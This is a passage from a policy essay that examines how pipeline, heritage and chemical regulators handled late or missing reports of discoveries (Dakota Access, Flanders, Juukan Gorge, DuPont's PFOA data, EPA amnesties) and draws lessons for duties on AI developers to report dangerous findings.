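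The commission found out because it had paid for its own inspector, but the inspector noticed the site because the company had fenced it off. If the crew had bulldozed the cairns on 17 October, the inspector would have seen graded soil four days later, like the soil on the rest of the route. This kind of inspection can catch a builder that protects a find without reporting it, but it will probably miss one that destroys the find.

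### A fine of $15,000

The North Dakota Public Service Commission's *Formal Complaint* (2016), filed on 7 November, sought fines of at least $10,000 for building without clearance and $5,000 for the late detour papers. Together, these came to about $4 per million dollars of the pipeline's cost. State law allowed up to $10,000 per violation per day, capped at $200,000 for a related series of violations. The commission's staff could have asked for $100,000 for two violations over the five days from 21 to 25 October. By the reasoning of the previous section, even $200,000 would deter only a company that expected to lose very little by waiting.

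The company contested the fine anyway. In its motion to dismiss the complaint, Dakota Access (2016) relied mainly on the word "willfully". The commission could fine a builder under the siting law only for wilful violations, and the statute did not define the term. The commission had asked the legislature in 2015 for power to penalise lesser degrees of fault, but the bill had failed. The company pointed out that Julie Fedorchak, the commissioner who had called for the complaint, had said the delay "could have been a miscommunication". She had also praised the company for bringing in the preservation office, which she called the most important thing.

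The permit set no deadline for telling the commission about a find, so the company also argued that it could not have wilfully missed one. Prescott (2016), an analyst on the commission's staff, had written to the company on 28 October that it must inform the commission at the same time as the Historical Society. That is a sensible reading of the permit condition, which names both bodies but does not explicitly require the company to inform them at the same time.

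The lack of a reporting deadline was a weaker defence to the charge of building without clearance, because the company had to wait for clearance no matter when it reported. The company argued that it needed no permission for a detour inside the corridor. The condition plainly protected the cairns, which the company never touched, but it was less clear whether crews could work around the fence while the commission decided. A duty to pause an AI model after a dangerous finding would be similarly unclear about what had to stop, because it could cover the model's release, its further training, or its use inside the company.

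In January 2017, the North Dakota Public Service Commission refused to dismiss the case. The commissioners wrote in their *Order on Motion to Dismiss Complaint* (2017) that the company had quoted Fedorchak out of context or wrongly, and that only a hearing could show whether the failure was wilful. Dakota Access (2017) then filed an answer in which it called the claims frivolous and asked the commission to pay its legal costs.

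That hearing never took place. In May the commission dropped the complaint and instead ordered the company to show why it should not be found in violation, which the commission considered more efficient. The company objected that this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. The commission postponed the August hearing so that both sides could argue the point in writing. The pipeline had been carrying oil since 1 June, so by then the case could no longer have delayed construction.

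### The settlement

The two sides settled in September 2017. Under the North Dakota Public Service Commission's *Settlement Agreement* (2017), the company paid no fine and admitted no fault, and both sides agreed that whether it had broken the law remained a "disputed question." In a news release the next day, the commission nevertheless called the failure to notify a violation.

In return, the company agreed to write a manual on unexpected finds for the pipeline industry, to teach the procedure at two industry events, and to pay for a well-known speaker to address the preservation office's staff. It also promised to plant 20,000 trees, which settled a separate complaint that it had cleared too many. It acknowledged that a builder must notify the commission of an unexpected find and get permission before proceeding.

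The commission defended these terms as more meaningful than a fine. The leader of the Standing Rock Sioux and a lawyer for local landowners thought the company had got off too lightly, according to Associated Press' *Tribal leader irked by state deal with Dakota Access builder* (2017).

Who was right depends partly on why the company failed to report. If its staff did not know the procedure, a manual and some training address the cause and may help other builders too. If the company knew the procedure and found it inconvenient, other builders learned from the settlement that the penalty for ignoring it is a manual and some training. A $15,000 fine would hardly have been a stronger deterrent. The commission mainly gave up a ruling on what "willfully" means, which it could have used against the next company.

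Lawrence Bender, the lawyer who had signed the company's October letter and its motion to dismiss, wrote the manual, *Energy Transmission Facilities Handbook*. In it he tells builders to halt work at the site, notify both bodies, and get the commission's clearance before they build a detour. That settles whether a detour needs clearance, in the commission's favour. The main text still gives no number of days for the notice. According to Associated Press' *Regulators*, the commission concluded in early 2019 that the company had met the terms, apart from some trees it had been allowed to plant later.

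### Flanders: a deadline and a public budget

The rules in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, have two features that the North Dakota permit lacked. Anyone who makes a chance find must report it to the regional heritage agency within three days. *Evaluatie archeologie 2024* (Meylemans, Haneca and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agency then assesses the find and, if it promises enough new knowledge, excavates. Because all reports go to one agency, nobody can assume that a different office has passed the message on.

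The finder and the landowner must leave the spot untouched for ten days after the report, though the agency can shorten or extend this period. The agency pays for the research, and the law provides for compensation if the interruption lasts more than 30 days. A builder therefore knows roughly how long a report will delay work, but still loses money. A contractor whose idle crew costs €5,000 a day would lose €50,000 in the first ten days, unless the crew could work elsewhere on the site.

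The agency received 144 reports of chance finds in 2023, and 13 of them led to an excavation (De Ketelaere and Vermeyen, 2024, *Evaluatie Archeologie 2023*). Handling all 144 reports cost €947,355, or about €6,600 each. About nine in ten reports did not lead to an excavation, which should reassure a builder who is wondering whether to report a find.

The 144 reports do not show how often builders report finds. The duty also applies to walkers and farmers, so not all the reports come from building sites, and nobody can calculate a reporting rate without knowing how many finds went unreported.

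The Flemish data allow a very rough check. Large or sensitive projects must have an archaeologist's assessment before they get a permit, and about one in eight permits for new buildings involved one in 2023. The agency accepted 2,382 assessments that year, which implies that up to about 16,700 new-building permits had none. When archaeologists completed their preliminary research, they recommended an excavation in about 12.7% of cases. If the unassessed sites were only a tenth as likely to hold something worth excavating, about 210 of them would still have done so, compared with the 13 excavations that followed chance finds.

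The figure of a tenth is a guess, and many of those projects are small houses whose foundations disturb little soil. The agency may also set a higher bar for digs it pays for than archaeologists do for digs the developer pays for. Builders may destroy some sites without recognising them, which is a failure of detection rather than reporting. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of what builders dig up is never reported to the agency.

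### Rewards for finders

Better counts exist for hobby searchers, especially metal detectorists. Flanders had 8,654 recognised detectorists at the end of 2023, and 204 of them, or 2.4%, filed a total of 1,188 reports that year. The others may have found nothing worth reporting, or not gone out at all, so the reporting rate among people with something to report must be higher than 2.4%, though by an unknown amount.

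The Dutch Heritage Act places a similar duty on finders. Anyone who finds an archaeological object must report it as soon as possible, and the object's owner must keep it available to researchers for six months. The state offers no general reward for reporting. In the Netherlands too, attempts to measure reporting have looked at metal detectorists.

England and Wales offer rewards to people who report treasure. Under the Treasure Act 1996, in force since September 1997, a person who finds treasure (roughly, old objects of gold or silver, and hoards of coins) must tell the coroner within 14 days of finding it or, if later, of first having reason to believe that it is treasure. If a museum wants the object, the finder and the landowner usually share a reward equal to its market value. A finder who fails to report can go to prison for up to three months.

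Reported treasure finds rose from a few dozen a year before the Treasure Act to more than a thousand a year by the early 2020s. The Crown had already been paying finders for decades under the older law of treasure trove. In 1997 the legal definition of treasure became much wider, so many more finds counted. The government also began to fund local officers who meet detectorists, identify their finds and help them with the paperwork. The hobby has grown too. The rise is therefore better evidence that people report more when the rules cover more finds and they know the person they report to than that they report more when they are paid.

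All these figures for detectorists describe hobbyists, who have more incentive than builders to report what they find. A hobbyist who reports a gold brooch loses an afternoon and may gain thousands of pounds. A ring of post-holes or four stone cairns can't be sold, so a reward at market value would give a builder nothing for reporting them, and the delay could cost a great deal.

For a builder, the equivalent of a reward is compensation for lost time. Flanders can afford to offer some because a few days' delay on a building site costs fairly little. Compensating an AI developer would cost far more. A single $200 million delay, the size assumed in the previous section, would cost roughly 200 times what Flanders spent on all its chance finds in 2023.

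## Juukan Gorge: what happens when the discovery comes after the permit

The permit for the Dakota Access pipeline required the builder to stop and wait if it found something new. At Juukan Gorge in Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto had a permit with no such condition. It had known about two rock shelters in the gorge for years, and in December 2013 the state consented to their destruction. In 2014, archaeologists working for the company found evidence that people had used one of the shelters for about 46,000 years. The consent remained valid, and in May 2020 a company blast wrecked that shelter and damaged the gorge around it.

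Juukan Gorge lies beside Rio Tinto's Brockman 4 iron ore mine, on the land of the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP) peoples.

### The consent and the excavation

Western Australia's *Aboriginal Heritage Act 1972* makes it an offence to damage an Aboriginal site unless the Minister for Aboriginal Affairs has consented under section 18. An advisory committee examines each application first. Ministers seldom refused consent. Between 2008 and 2011 they approved 302 of 360 applications, including 12 against the committee's advice.

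Rio Tinto considered four designs for extending its pit. Only one required destroying the shelters, and the company chose it because it gave access to the most ore, according to *Never Again* (2020), the interim report of a federal parliamentary inquiry by the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia. The inquiry found no evidence that the company had shown the PKKP the other three designs.

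The Scoop opinion piece *Irresponsible Happenings* gives the value of the ore as A$135 million, while NIRS, an Indigenous radio service, gives it as $188 million. These may be the same sum in different currencies, because US$135 million was worth about A$188 million in August 2020.

The application was poor. According to the final report of the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia (2021), the form gave the shelters' ethnographic significance as "N/A", although an ethnographer had reported new information about the gorge earlier that year. The form also left out an archaeologist's recommendation to preserve the shelter called Juukan 2. State officials did not check the form against the attached reports. The draft stated plainly that the mine would destroy the shelters, but Rio Tinto sent it to a regional organisation instead of the PKKP's own corporation, and the organisation did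 not pass it on. The minister consented on one condition, that the company report the extent of the damage afterwards.

In 2014 archaeologists excavated the shelters to rescue what they could before the mine reached them, and recovered about 7,000 artefacts. One was part of a 4,000-year-old belt of human hair, which geneticists matched to living PKKP people. Another was a 28,000-year-old bone tool, among the oldest of its kind found in Australia, according to DCCEEW's *Government Response to the Inquiry into the Destruction of Juukan Gorge*, a speech by the federal environment minister. The archaeologists' report called Juukan 2 a place of "the highest archaeological significance in Australia". Rio Tinto paid for the report and for a documentary about the shelters.

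### Why the consent still stood

Section 15 of the heritage act required people to report only the existence of an Aboriginal site, and exempted them if they had reason to think the registrar already knew about it. Nothing required Rio Tinto to tell the minister that a site he had already considered was much more important than he had thought, or to pause while he reconsidered. Only the landowner, which in practice meant the mining company, could appeal against his decision.

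Winyama's *A Way Forward After Juukan Gorge* quotes Tony Buti, a later Minister for Aboriginal Affairs, as saying that the tragedy "occurred because new information about the caves was not disclosed". That is at most half of the explanation. Rio Tinto told the inquiry that it had shared information about the shelters' age with government agencies on several occasions, and the documentary suggests that the shelters were not being kept secret. Even a minister who knew everything could not have withdrawn the consent. Ben Wyatt, who held the office in 2020, told the inquiry that once a minister had granted consent, "there is effectively nothing I can do".

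The usual order of work made this gap worse. The Wintawari Guruma Aboriginal Corporation, which represents another Pilbara people, complained to the inquiry that ministers approved the destruction of sites on preliminary information and made fuller investigation a condition of the consent. Under that practice, the best evidence about a site comes after the decision to destroy it, when excavation can save the artefacts but not the site.

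### How the shelters dropped out of the plans

Once the archaeologists had removed the artefacts, Rio Tinto treated the shelters as needing no further attention. Chris Salisbury, who ran its iron ore division, told the inquiry that the company had taken the shelters off the list of heritage sites in its mine-planning system. The staff who planned the drilling and loading therefore saw no warning, and nothing prompted them to talk to the PKKP as the pit approached.

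In August 2020 Rio Tinto published its own account of the failure, *Board review of cultural heritage management*. In passages quoted by the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia, the board accepted that the reports of 2013 and 2014 had given the company grounds to reassess its mine plan. It blamed poor coordination and a work culture at the mine that focused on getting consents and gave too little attention to what people learned afterwards. From 2014, different departments had different data on where the heritage sites were. Signs that the PKKP's views were changing never reached senior managers.

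Two former Rio Tinto advisers on community relations, Glynn Cochrane and Bruce Harvey, gave the inquiry a harsher explanation. They said a 2016 restructuring had taken responsibility for relations with Aboriginal groups away from the mine managers and given it to people whose skills were in public relations. The board review also acknowledged that the company had lost some of its knowledge of the shelters through staff changes.

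The inquiry thought the review had not fully confronted these problems. It described the company's conduct as incompetence at best and deliberate misdirection at worst. The evidence fits a mixture of the two. The company chose the pit design in 2013 knowing it would destroy the shelters. Its planning system suggests that after 2014 nobody weighed the new evidence and rejected it, because nobody had the job of revisiting the decision. By mid-May 2020, however, the company could no longer claim to be unaware of the problem.

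### The last eleven days

Rio Tinto and the PKKP disagree about whether the PKKP knew the shelters would be destroyed. The PKKP's heritage manager, Heather Builth, testified that she asked a mine manager about the shelters in October 2019 and that he told her they were in no danger. Rio Tinto denies this. It points to years of meetings about the application and says its records show no significant opposition. The lack of significant opposition in its records is weak evidence of agreement, because the PKKP had signed contracts with Rio Tinto that prevented them from objecting to its projects. A PKKP representative told the inquiry that their own advisers had said they could not raise the matter even with the company.

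On 13 May 2020 Rio Tinto loaded explosives into 226 of the 382 holes it had drilled. Two days later the PKKP learned that the blast was imminent and asked the company to protect the shelters. The company told them that all the holes were already full. Its technical staff also believed this when they postponed the blast, so nobody ordered the crews to stop, and they loaded the remaining holes. The company had already paid for a report that contained evidence of the site's importance, but according to Builth, its heritage staff asked her on 17 May for information that might show the site was important enough to stop the blast.

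On 19 May the PKKP told their lawyers to seek an emergency order under federal law, but under their contract they could not apply without Rio Tinto's consent and 30 business days' notice. Explosives experts had also advised that the charges could not safely stay in the ground for long.

Before the blast on 24 May, the company removed the charges from seven holes because it had discovered that the blast would damage three heritage sites besides the shelters, for which it had no section 18 consent. The PKKP representatives thought it was trying to spare the shelters. Rio Tinto maintains that the first 226 holes did most of the damage to the shelters, so loading the others made no real difference to them. But the company unloaded explosives where damage would have been a crime and left them in place where it had consent, which shows that the heritage act could still influence it a few days before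 a blast.

### The price for the company

Rio Tinto had broken no law by destroying the shelters, so the state could not fine it. The board at first cut the bonuses of Salisbury, chief executive Jean-Sébastien Jacques and head of corporate relations Simone Niven. Investors objected that this was too little, and in September 2020 the company announced that all three would leave. Rio Tinto also agreed to stop mining in the gorge area and began to renegotiate its contracts with Aboriginal groups.

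These consequences were serious, but they depended on publicity. The site was 46,000 years old and well documented, and it was destroyed shortly before an annual week devoted to reconciliation with Aboriginal Australians. Eastern Guruma people, whose country is also in the Pilbara, told the inquiry that mining had destroyed at least 434 heritage sites there. Few of those losses made international news, and managers who expect no publicity have little reason to fear how investors will react.

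### A duty to tell the minister

Western Australia began reviewing its heritage law in 2018 and passed a new act in 2021, which took full effect in July 2023. The draft of that act let the minister order a company to stop and allowed new information to be taken into account. Farmers and other landowners protested that the new system was too complicated, and in August 2023 the government announced that it would return to the 1972 act with amendments. *Same but different* (2024), a summary by the law firm Granich Partners, records that the repeal became law on 24 October. The amended act took effect on 15 November.

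The government kept one reform to address the gap that Juukan Gorge exposed. A landowner with a section 18 consent must tell the minister about new information within 21 days of learning it. The law firm Lavan gives a site's age and significance as examples of such information, so the 2014 excavation would almost certainly have triggered the duty. The minister must then reconsider the original consent, according to the Western Australian Government's *Aboriginal Heritage Act in Western Australia*. That government summary lists no automatic pause while the minister decides. The 21-day deadline is also longer than the eleven days the company took at Juukan Gorge from loading the first explosives to the blast.

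Aboriginal groups with native title (legally recognised rights to their traditional land) can now ask a tribunal to review a minister's decision. Moray & Agnew's *Western Australia replaces the Aboriginal Cultural Heritage Act 2021* adds that a contract with a landowner can no longer prevent this. This right to review may matter as much as a company's duty to notify the minister, because the groups often take part in the surveys and may know what the company has found. However, they sometimes ask a company to keep survey results confidential, and the law firm Ashurst points out that this conflicts with the duty to notify.

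The reform also gives companies a reason to commission less research, much as the forest owners had a reason to cut their pines early. Under the old act, Rio Tinto could pay for a thorough excavation without risking its consent. A company in the same position today could lose access to the ore if the archaeologists found something remarkable. The minister can limit this incentive by making an excavation a condition of the consent, but would do better to require it before deciding.

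### Eight amended consents

Landowners have used the new procedure at least a little. The minister must publish each decision that follows from new information, and the Western Australian Government's *Ministerial decisions made under section 18(6A) of the Aboriginal Heritage Act 1972* (2024) lists eight:

| Landowner | Date of the original consents | Minister's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hamersley Iron, a Rio Tinto company | December 2008, February 2013, December 2013, August 2019 | All four amended, 19 September 2024 |
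| Kimberley Mineral Sands | August 2019, June 2021 | Both amended, 26 September 2024 |
| Perth Airport | December 2016, May 2018 | Both amended, 3 December 2024 |

The oldest of these consents had been in force for almost 16 years, and under the previous law the minister could not have reopened any of them. The list omits what the landowners had learned, how the minister changed the consents, and whether work continued in the meantime, so we cannot tell whether the amendments saved any sites or were only administrative.

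As of May 2026 the list contained no decision later than December 2024. Landowners may have found nothing new in those 17 months, they may have stopped notifying the minister, or the government may have been slow to update the page. The eight decisions seem few compared with the 302 consents that ministers granted between 2008 and 2011 alone, although many of those projects will have finished before the duty began.

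It is also odd that the minister amended all eight consents. In Flanders, most reports of chance finds led to no excavation, as one would expect when people report small discoveries as well as large ones. If Western Australian landowners were reporting every new fact about a site, some of those facts should have made no difference to the consent. Perhaps landowners notify the minister only when a change is plainly necessary, or perhaps officials deal with minor notifications without a formal decision. A published count of notifications would help settle the question.

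A minister who cannot revisit an approval can only base it on what people know that day. At Juukan Gorge, a duty to report the 2014 findings would have achieved little by itself, because the minister could not have reconsidered the consent. To protect the shelters, a report would also have had to reopen the consent and stop the blasting until he decided. The American state laws on AI neither reopen a decision nor stop work when a developer discovers a dangerous capability in a model it has already released. There is no approval to reconsider because the state never approved the release.

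## Chemical hazards: DuPont, the 1991 amnesty and the discount for confession

A chemical maker in the United States can also discover that a product it already sells is dangerous. Most chemicals in use before the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 never needed government approval, so regulators have no permit to reopen. Section 8(e) of the act instead requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment.

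Congress did not think that chemical companies would share bad news voluntarily. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (Hathaway, Hayes and Rawson, 1994), Congress had evidence that asbestos companies had kept the health effects of their product secret. Large quantities of the pesticide kepone had also entered the Chesapeake Bay, and nobody notified the authorities until the pesticide had severely damaged aquatic life.

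A report under section 8(e) does not by itself stop a chemical from being made or sold. The EPA screens each report and decides whether to look further. For decades the agency could do little about a chemical already on the market. It spent ten years on a rule banning asbestos products, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the rule.

### Where judgement enters, and when the clock starts

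The EPA published its interpretation of section 8(e) in 1978. A company deciding whether it must report an effect has to consider how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure is needed to require a report. The EPA assumes exposure for cancer and birth defects, so a significant rise in tumours among laboratory rats is enough. The evidence need not be conclusive, and preliminary results can count.

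Some companies used this room for judgement to withhold results. EPA complained in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) that companies were running further assessments on serious findings and wrongly discounting them. It told them not to dismiss birth defects on the grounds that the chemical had also poisoned the mothers, or nerve damage on the grounds that the chemical was still in development and the company believed nobody was exposed to it. An AI developer could similarly dismiss a finding about an unreleased model by arguing that nobody is exposed to it.

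A company may also keep quiet about a study that falls below minimum professional standards or only confirms a well-established effect. Hathaway and colleagues explain that the EPA reads the second exception narrowly. The new study must nearly duplicate the old one, with the same species, doses and route into the body.

The statute's only deadline is "immediately", which the EPA first interpreted as 15 working days and in 2003 extended to 30 calendar days. Under EPA guidance, companies must report emergencies at once by telephone but have 90 days to report other incidents of contamination.

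The reporting period starts when any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of the information obtains it. This is stricter than California's "discovering", which is undefined. In the earlier example of the altered safety log, the period would start when the engineer saw the log, if she could understand what it meant, and the lawyers' later deliberations would count towards it. The duty also covers old information, so a toxicologist who finds a memorandum from before 1976 may have to report it.

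The rule also covers information that a reasonably prudent person in the same position would have had, and the EPA warns that deliberately avoiding information does not remove the duty to report. The rule should therefore apply to a manager who leaves a report unread, but it probably does not apply to a company that never commissions a study, because section 8(e) does not require anyone to test a chemical. The reports come from companies that do test. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* estimates that about 35 companies file 552 reports a year, and explains that larger companies tend to have the money for toxicity testing.

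Employees can be personally liable. According to EPA's *Reporting Requirements*, an employee who passes the information on is protected if the company has an internal procedure for handling such findings, but the people who run the procedure can still face civil and criminal penalties. A knowing or wilful violation can lead to a year in prison. On paper, then, section 8(e) addresses two weaknesses of the AI laws, which are vague about when the reporting clock starts and leave managers with something to gain from staying silent.

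### What DuPont knew about PFOA

In 1951, DuPont began using PFOA, a synthetic compound used in making Teflon, at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. The human body takes more than four years to get rid of half the PFOA in it.

The EPA (2013), in its memorandum on the case it later brought, dates the first unreported finding to June 1981. DuPont had tested the blood of pregnant workers and their babies and found that PFOA crosses the placenta, which until then only animal studies had shown. Nathaniel Rich (2016), in the New York Times Magazine article *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare*, adds that two of the seven babies had eye defects. Seven births are too few to establish a cause, and the EPA based its charge only on the finding that PFOA passes from mother to child.

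From 1984 DuPont also sampled drinking water around the plant. In June 1991 it set a community guideline of one part per billion, which it later described as provisional until the following February. That same month it found PFOA in a new well 2.7 miles from the plant. According to the EPA's lawyers, the company then reviewed seven years of water samples, including one with 3.9 parts per billion, and decided it did not need to report them.

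In May 1997 the EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, under the plant's hazardous-waste permit. The company replied a month later and left out the 1981 blood results.

The EPA learned of DuPont's findings on 6 March 2001, almost twenty years after the company did. Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over contamination, had obtained its internal documents and sent copies to the agency. No inspector had found anything, and an inspector would have been very unlikely to notice a blood test in a company file. Bilott could demand the files because the pollution had affected people outside the company who were able to sue.

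The EPA filed its complaint in July 2004. Within a month DuPont received blood tests from twelve people who lived near the plant, with PFOA levels between 15.7 and 128 parts per billion, compared with about 5 in the general population. Bilott, not DuPont, sent these results to the EPA on 15 September. The agency added a charge because DuPont had missed the 30-day reporting limit by ten days. DuPont missed it while defending itself against a charge of not reporting on PFOA, which suggests that it still disagreed with the EPA about what it had to report. DuPont maintained that the earlier information did not show a substantial risk.

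### What twenty years of silence cost

DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability, the Los Angeles Times reported in *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. It paid a fine of $10.25 million and promised to spend $6.25 million on researching whether nine of its products broke down into PFOA and on making chemistry teaching safer in local schools. The EPA (2005) called the fine the largest civil administrative penalty in its history.

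The law allowed a far larger fine, up to $25,000 a day and $27,500 a day after January 1997. For the 1981 blood results alone, the maximum came to $183.8 million. But the EPA's lawyers doubted they could win that much. DuPont could argue that the missing data had not "directly disrupted" the agency's work, in which case the EPA's own penalty policy divided the daily fine by thirty. It could also invoke a five-year limit on old violations.

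| What the judge might have decided about the 1981 blood results | Largest fine |
|---|---|
| Full daily fine for all twenty years | $183.8 million |
| Full daily fine, but only for the five years before the complaint | $16.6 million |
| All twenty years, but no direct disruption | $6.1 million |
| Five years and no direct disruption | $0.55 million |
| Too late to bring the charge at all | Nothing |

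The last amount above zero combines the two reductions. No judge had ever imposed the full daily maximum under section 8(e), and the largest previous payment for breaking it was $1 million. A company checking the rule in 1990 would have found a high maximum penalty that no one had paid. On these figures, the settlement was a reasonable deal for the EPA, which could have recovered nothing. The five-year limit is the most troubling part for other reporting duties because, if courts apply it, a company that hides a finding for twenty years pays no more than one that hides it for five.

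Rich puts the profit on products made with PFOA at $1 billion a year. The whole settlement, including the projects, equalled about six days of that profit, or roughly $840,000 for each year of silence. If an early report had led customers or regulators to reduce the profits by even a tenth of one percent, silence would have cost DuPont less than reporting, even if the company had known for certain that it would be caught. The profits were presumably smaller in the 1980s, but even much smaller profits would have far exceeded $840,000 a year.

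The EPA considered whether DuPont had gained financially from its silence and, using its standard method for reporting duties, concluded that the gain was much smaller than the fine. That method is very unlikely to have included profits that a timely report might have put at risk, and it may have included little more than the cost of preparing the reports. The agency currently estimates that a section 8(e) report takes about 50 hours and costs about $5,000.

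Private lawsuits cost DuPont much more than the fine. In 2017 the company and Chemours, which it had created to take over the business, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 claims of illness. But the prospect of such claims may also have given DuPont a reason to stay silent. Section 8(e) reports are public unless they contain trade secrets, so a report in 1981 could have led to lawsuits twenty years sooner.

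The missing information mattered to the EPA, whose later orders to protect drinking water around the plant drew partly on data from the settlement. The complaint also seems to have affected other companies, as the EPA noted a significant increase in section 8(e) reports after it sued DuPont in July 2004. Their chemicals had not suddenly become more dangerous, so the companies had either been under-reporting or had started sending in doubtful cases to be safe.

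### The amnesty of 1991

The EPA had already tried to collect overdue reports by offering lower fines. In February 1991 it announced the Compliance Audit Program, a one-time amnesty under which companies would search their files for studies they should have reported. A company paid $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. In exchange, the EPA gave up all further civil claims over the lateness of those studies. It warned companies not taking part that it intended to pursue violations actively.

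This is close to the bargain Kaplow and Shavell describe, in which a small, certain penalty replaces a large, uncertain one. Companies had told the EPA that its normal fines discouraged them from searching old files. With a fixed schedule of fines, a company could work out roughly what a search would cost before it joined the amnesty.

Hathaway and colleagues report that about 125 companies registered for the amnesty and sent in "thousands of studies" on toxicity. The EPA counts 123 companies that had settled by 1996. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, each company had an average of 16 studies in its files that it now treated as overdue. Several companies paid the full $1 million, so each of them submitted at least 67 studies if all involved humans, and at least 167 if none did.

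These numbers do not prove that the companies had broken the law thousands of times, because the agreement treated every submitted study as a violation, whether or not it was reportable. Companies also had good reasons to submit doubtful studies. The fine for a ten-year-old animal study could reach about $3 million at the reduced daily rate that the EPA applied to less serious violations in the DuPont case. Paying $6,000 to remove that risk makes sense if there is even a one-in-500 chance that the EPA will later find the study and win the case. Once a company had reached the $1 million cap, submitting more studies meant more paperwork but no further penalty, so it had little reason to hold any back.

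The companies also complained that the EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, which the agency denied. Hathaway and colleagues, whose law firm advises industry, write that the two sides had no common understanding of what was reportable. If so, part of the backlog came from honest disagreement.

Even if nine out of ten studies had never been reportable, 2,000 submissions would still include 200 late reports. The count also leaves out companies that did not join and studies that participants held back. The amnesty is therefore strong evidence that under-reporting was common, but it does not show the rate. Estimating that would have required checking the studies in a random sample of company files, including those of companies outside the programme, against the 1978 guidance.

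### What the amnesty missed

DuPont signed the agreement in July 1991 and settled in October 1996, but the EPA still did not have the 1981 blood results. DuPont could have reported them under the agreement for a penalty of no more than $15,000. It eventually paid a fine nearly 700 times as large, mostly because of those results.

One explanation is that the company's reviewers sincerely thought the results were not reportable. DuPont later argued that they only confirmed animal data it had already submitted, although the EPA's narrow exception for confirmation required the same species. The other explanation is that DuPont feared the consequences of reporting more than the fine. An amnesty can lower the penalty for reporting late, but it does not protect the company from customers, regulators and injured neighbours who learn what the study found, so it works best when lateness is the only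 embarrassing thing about a finding.

The amnesty also damaged the EPA's case over the drinking water. After companies asked what they had to report about contamination, the agency suspended the part of its guidance on chemicals that had spread widely through the environment in June 1991. It told companies to use reasonable judgement under the statute until it had written better guidance. DuPont reviewed its water samples six days after the suspension.

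EPA did not finish the new guidance, *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance*, until 2003. Under it, a chemical's presence in the environment is not reportable by itself. The chemical must also be known to cause serious harm, and people or other organisms must have had significant exposure to it or be likely to have it.

In a June 1996 addendum, the EPA had promised DuPont not to seek fines over contamination data that "predates the effective date of the final revised guidance". DuPont argued that this covered everything up to 2003. The EPA answered that it had forgiven only old data and that the duty to report had continued. The judge wrote that she was "having great difficulty making sense" of how the documents fitted together, and refused to decide the question without a hearing. In the settlement talks the EPA valued this charge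 at about $1 million, counting only the years from 1992 to 1996, and accepted that it might have recovered nothing.

A government that offers AI developers an amnesty for old incidents could avoid this problem by naming a fixed date in the waiver and keeping the existing rules in force while it rewrites them. The EPA has not fully fixed its own guidance. When it consulted companies for its latest paperwork review, 3M pointed to confusing areas and outdated information, and the agency promised a new draft for public comment in 2026.

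### The Audit Policy and its conditions

The EPA made leniency permanent with its Audit Policy of 1995, which covers violations of environmental law in general. Under the version it adopted in 2000, the agency waived the punitive part of a fine entirely if a company met nine conditions:

- It found the violation through an audit or another systematic check.
- No law, permit or order had required the monitoring that revealed it.
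- It told the EPA within 21 days.
- It did so before the government or a private litigant would have found the violation anyway.
- It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days.
- It took steps to prevent another.
- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at the same site in the past three years, or been part of a wider pattern over five.
- The violation had not caused serious harm, created an imminent danger or broken an existing order or settlement.
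- It cooperated with the agency.

A company that met every condition except the systematic check received a 75% reduction. The EPA could still collect any money the company had saved by breaking the rule. The 21-day period began when anyone working for the company had an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation had, or might have, occurred.

Several of these conditions deny the discount to a company that confesses only when it is about to be caught. But the conditions also exclude a company whose violation has seriously hurt people, which gives it less reason to come forward when silence is most tempting. If a state copied the condition on required monitoring into an AI law, a developer might get the discount only for findings from tests it had never promised to run, because SB 53 already requires it to run the tests that its published framework promises.

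EPA's *Audit Policy Update* (1996) records that 53 companies had confessed by then and 13 had settled. Of those 13, 12 paid no penalty and the other received a large reduction. One company had been unsafely storing 65 large electrical capacitors containing more than 195 pounds of toxic PCBs. It disposed of them properly, and the EPA waived its $15,000 fine.

### Who confesses, and to what

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) combined records of disclosures under the Audit Policy with records of the EPA's inspections and enforcement. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently faced one of several kinds of enforcement. Legal immunity for disclosed violations also made disclosure more likely. The theory of leniency predicts this, since a recent inspection makes discovery seem more probable. But the study cannot fully rule out a simpler explanation, that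 inspectors visit places where they expect problems, and places with more problems have more to disclose.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) compared facilities that had disclosed violations with similar ones that had not, to test whether disclosure is a sign that a company polices itself. Regulators treated it as a good sign and paid less attention to the facilities that disclosed. On average, those facilities did not abuse this trust and went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. A company could still confess to a missing form to keep inspectors away from a leaking tank.

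Short and Toffel found in a related 2010 article, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, that companies with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises to police themselves, and that companies under heavy surveillance were more likely to. A regulator that relaxes inspections for every company that confesses would therefore remove the pressure from some of the companies that need it.

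Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared violations that companies had disclosed under the Audit Policy with those that the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and more often concerned reporting and record-keeping than pollution.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because EPA inspectors look for serious violations and so find more of them. Paperwork errors may also be the most common violation, in which case an honest audit would mostly find those. But a company also has good reason to confess small violations, for which the discount covers most of the cost, and to hesitate over large ones, which have worse consequences than the fine. DuPont's conduct in the amnesty fits that pattern.

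## Sewage works in England and factories in Gujarat: who takes the measurement and who pays the auditor

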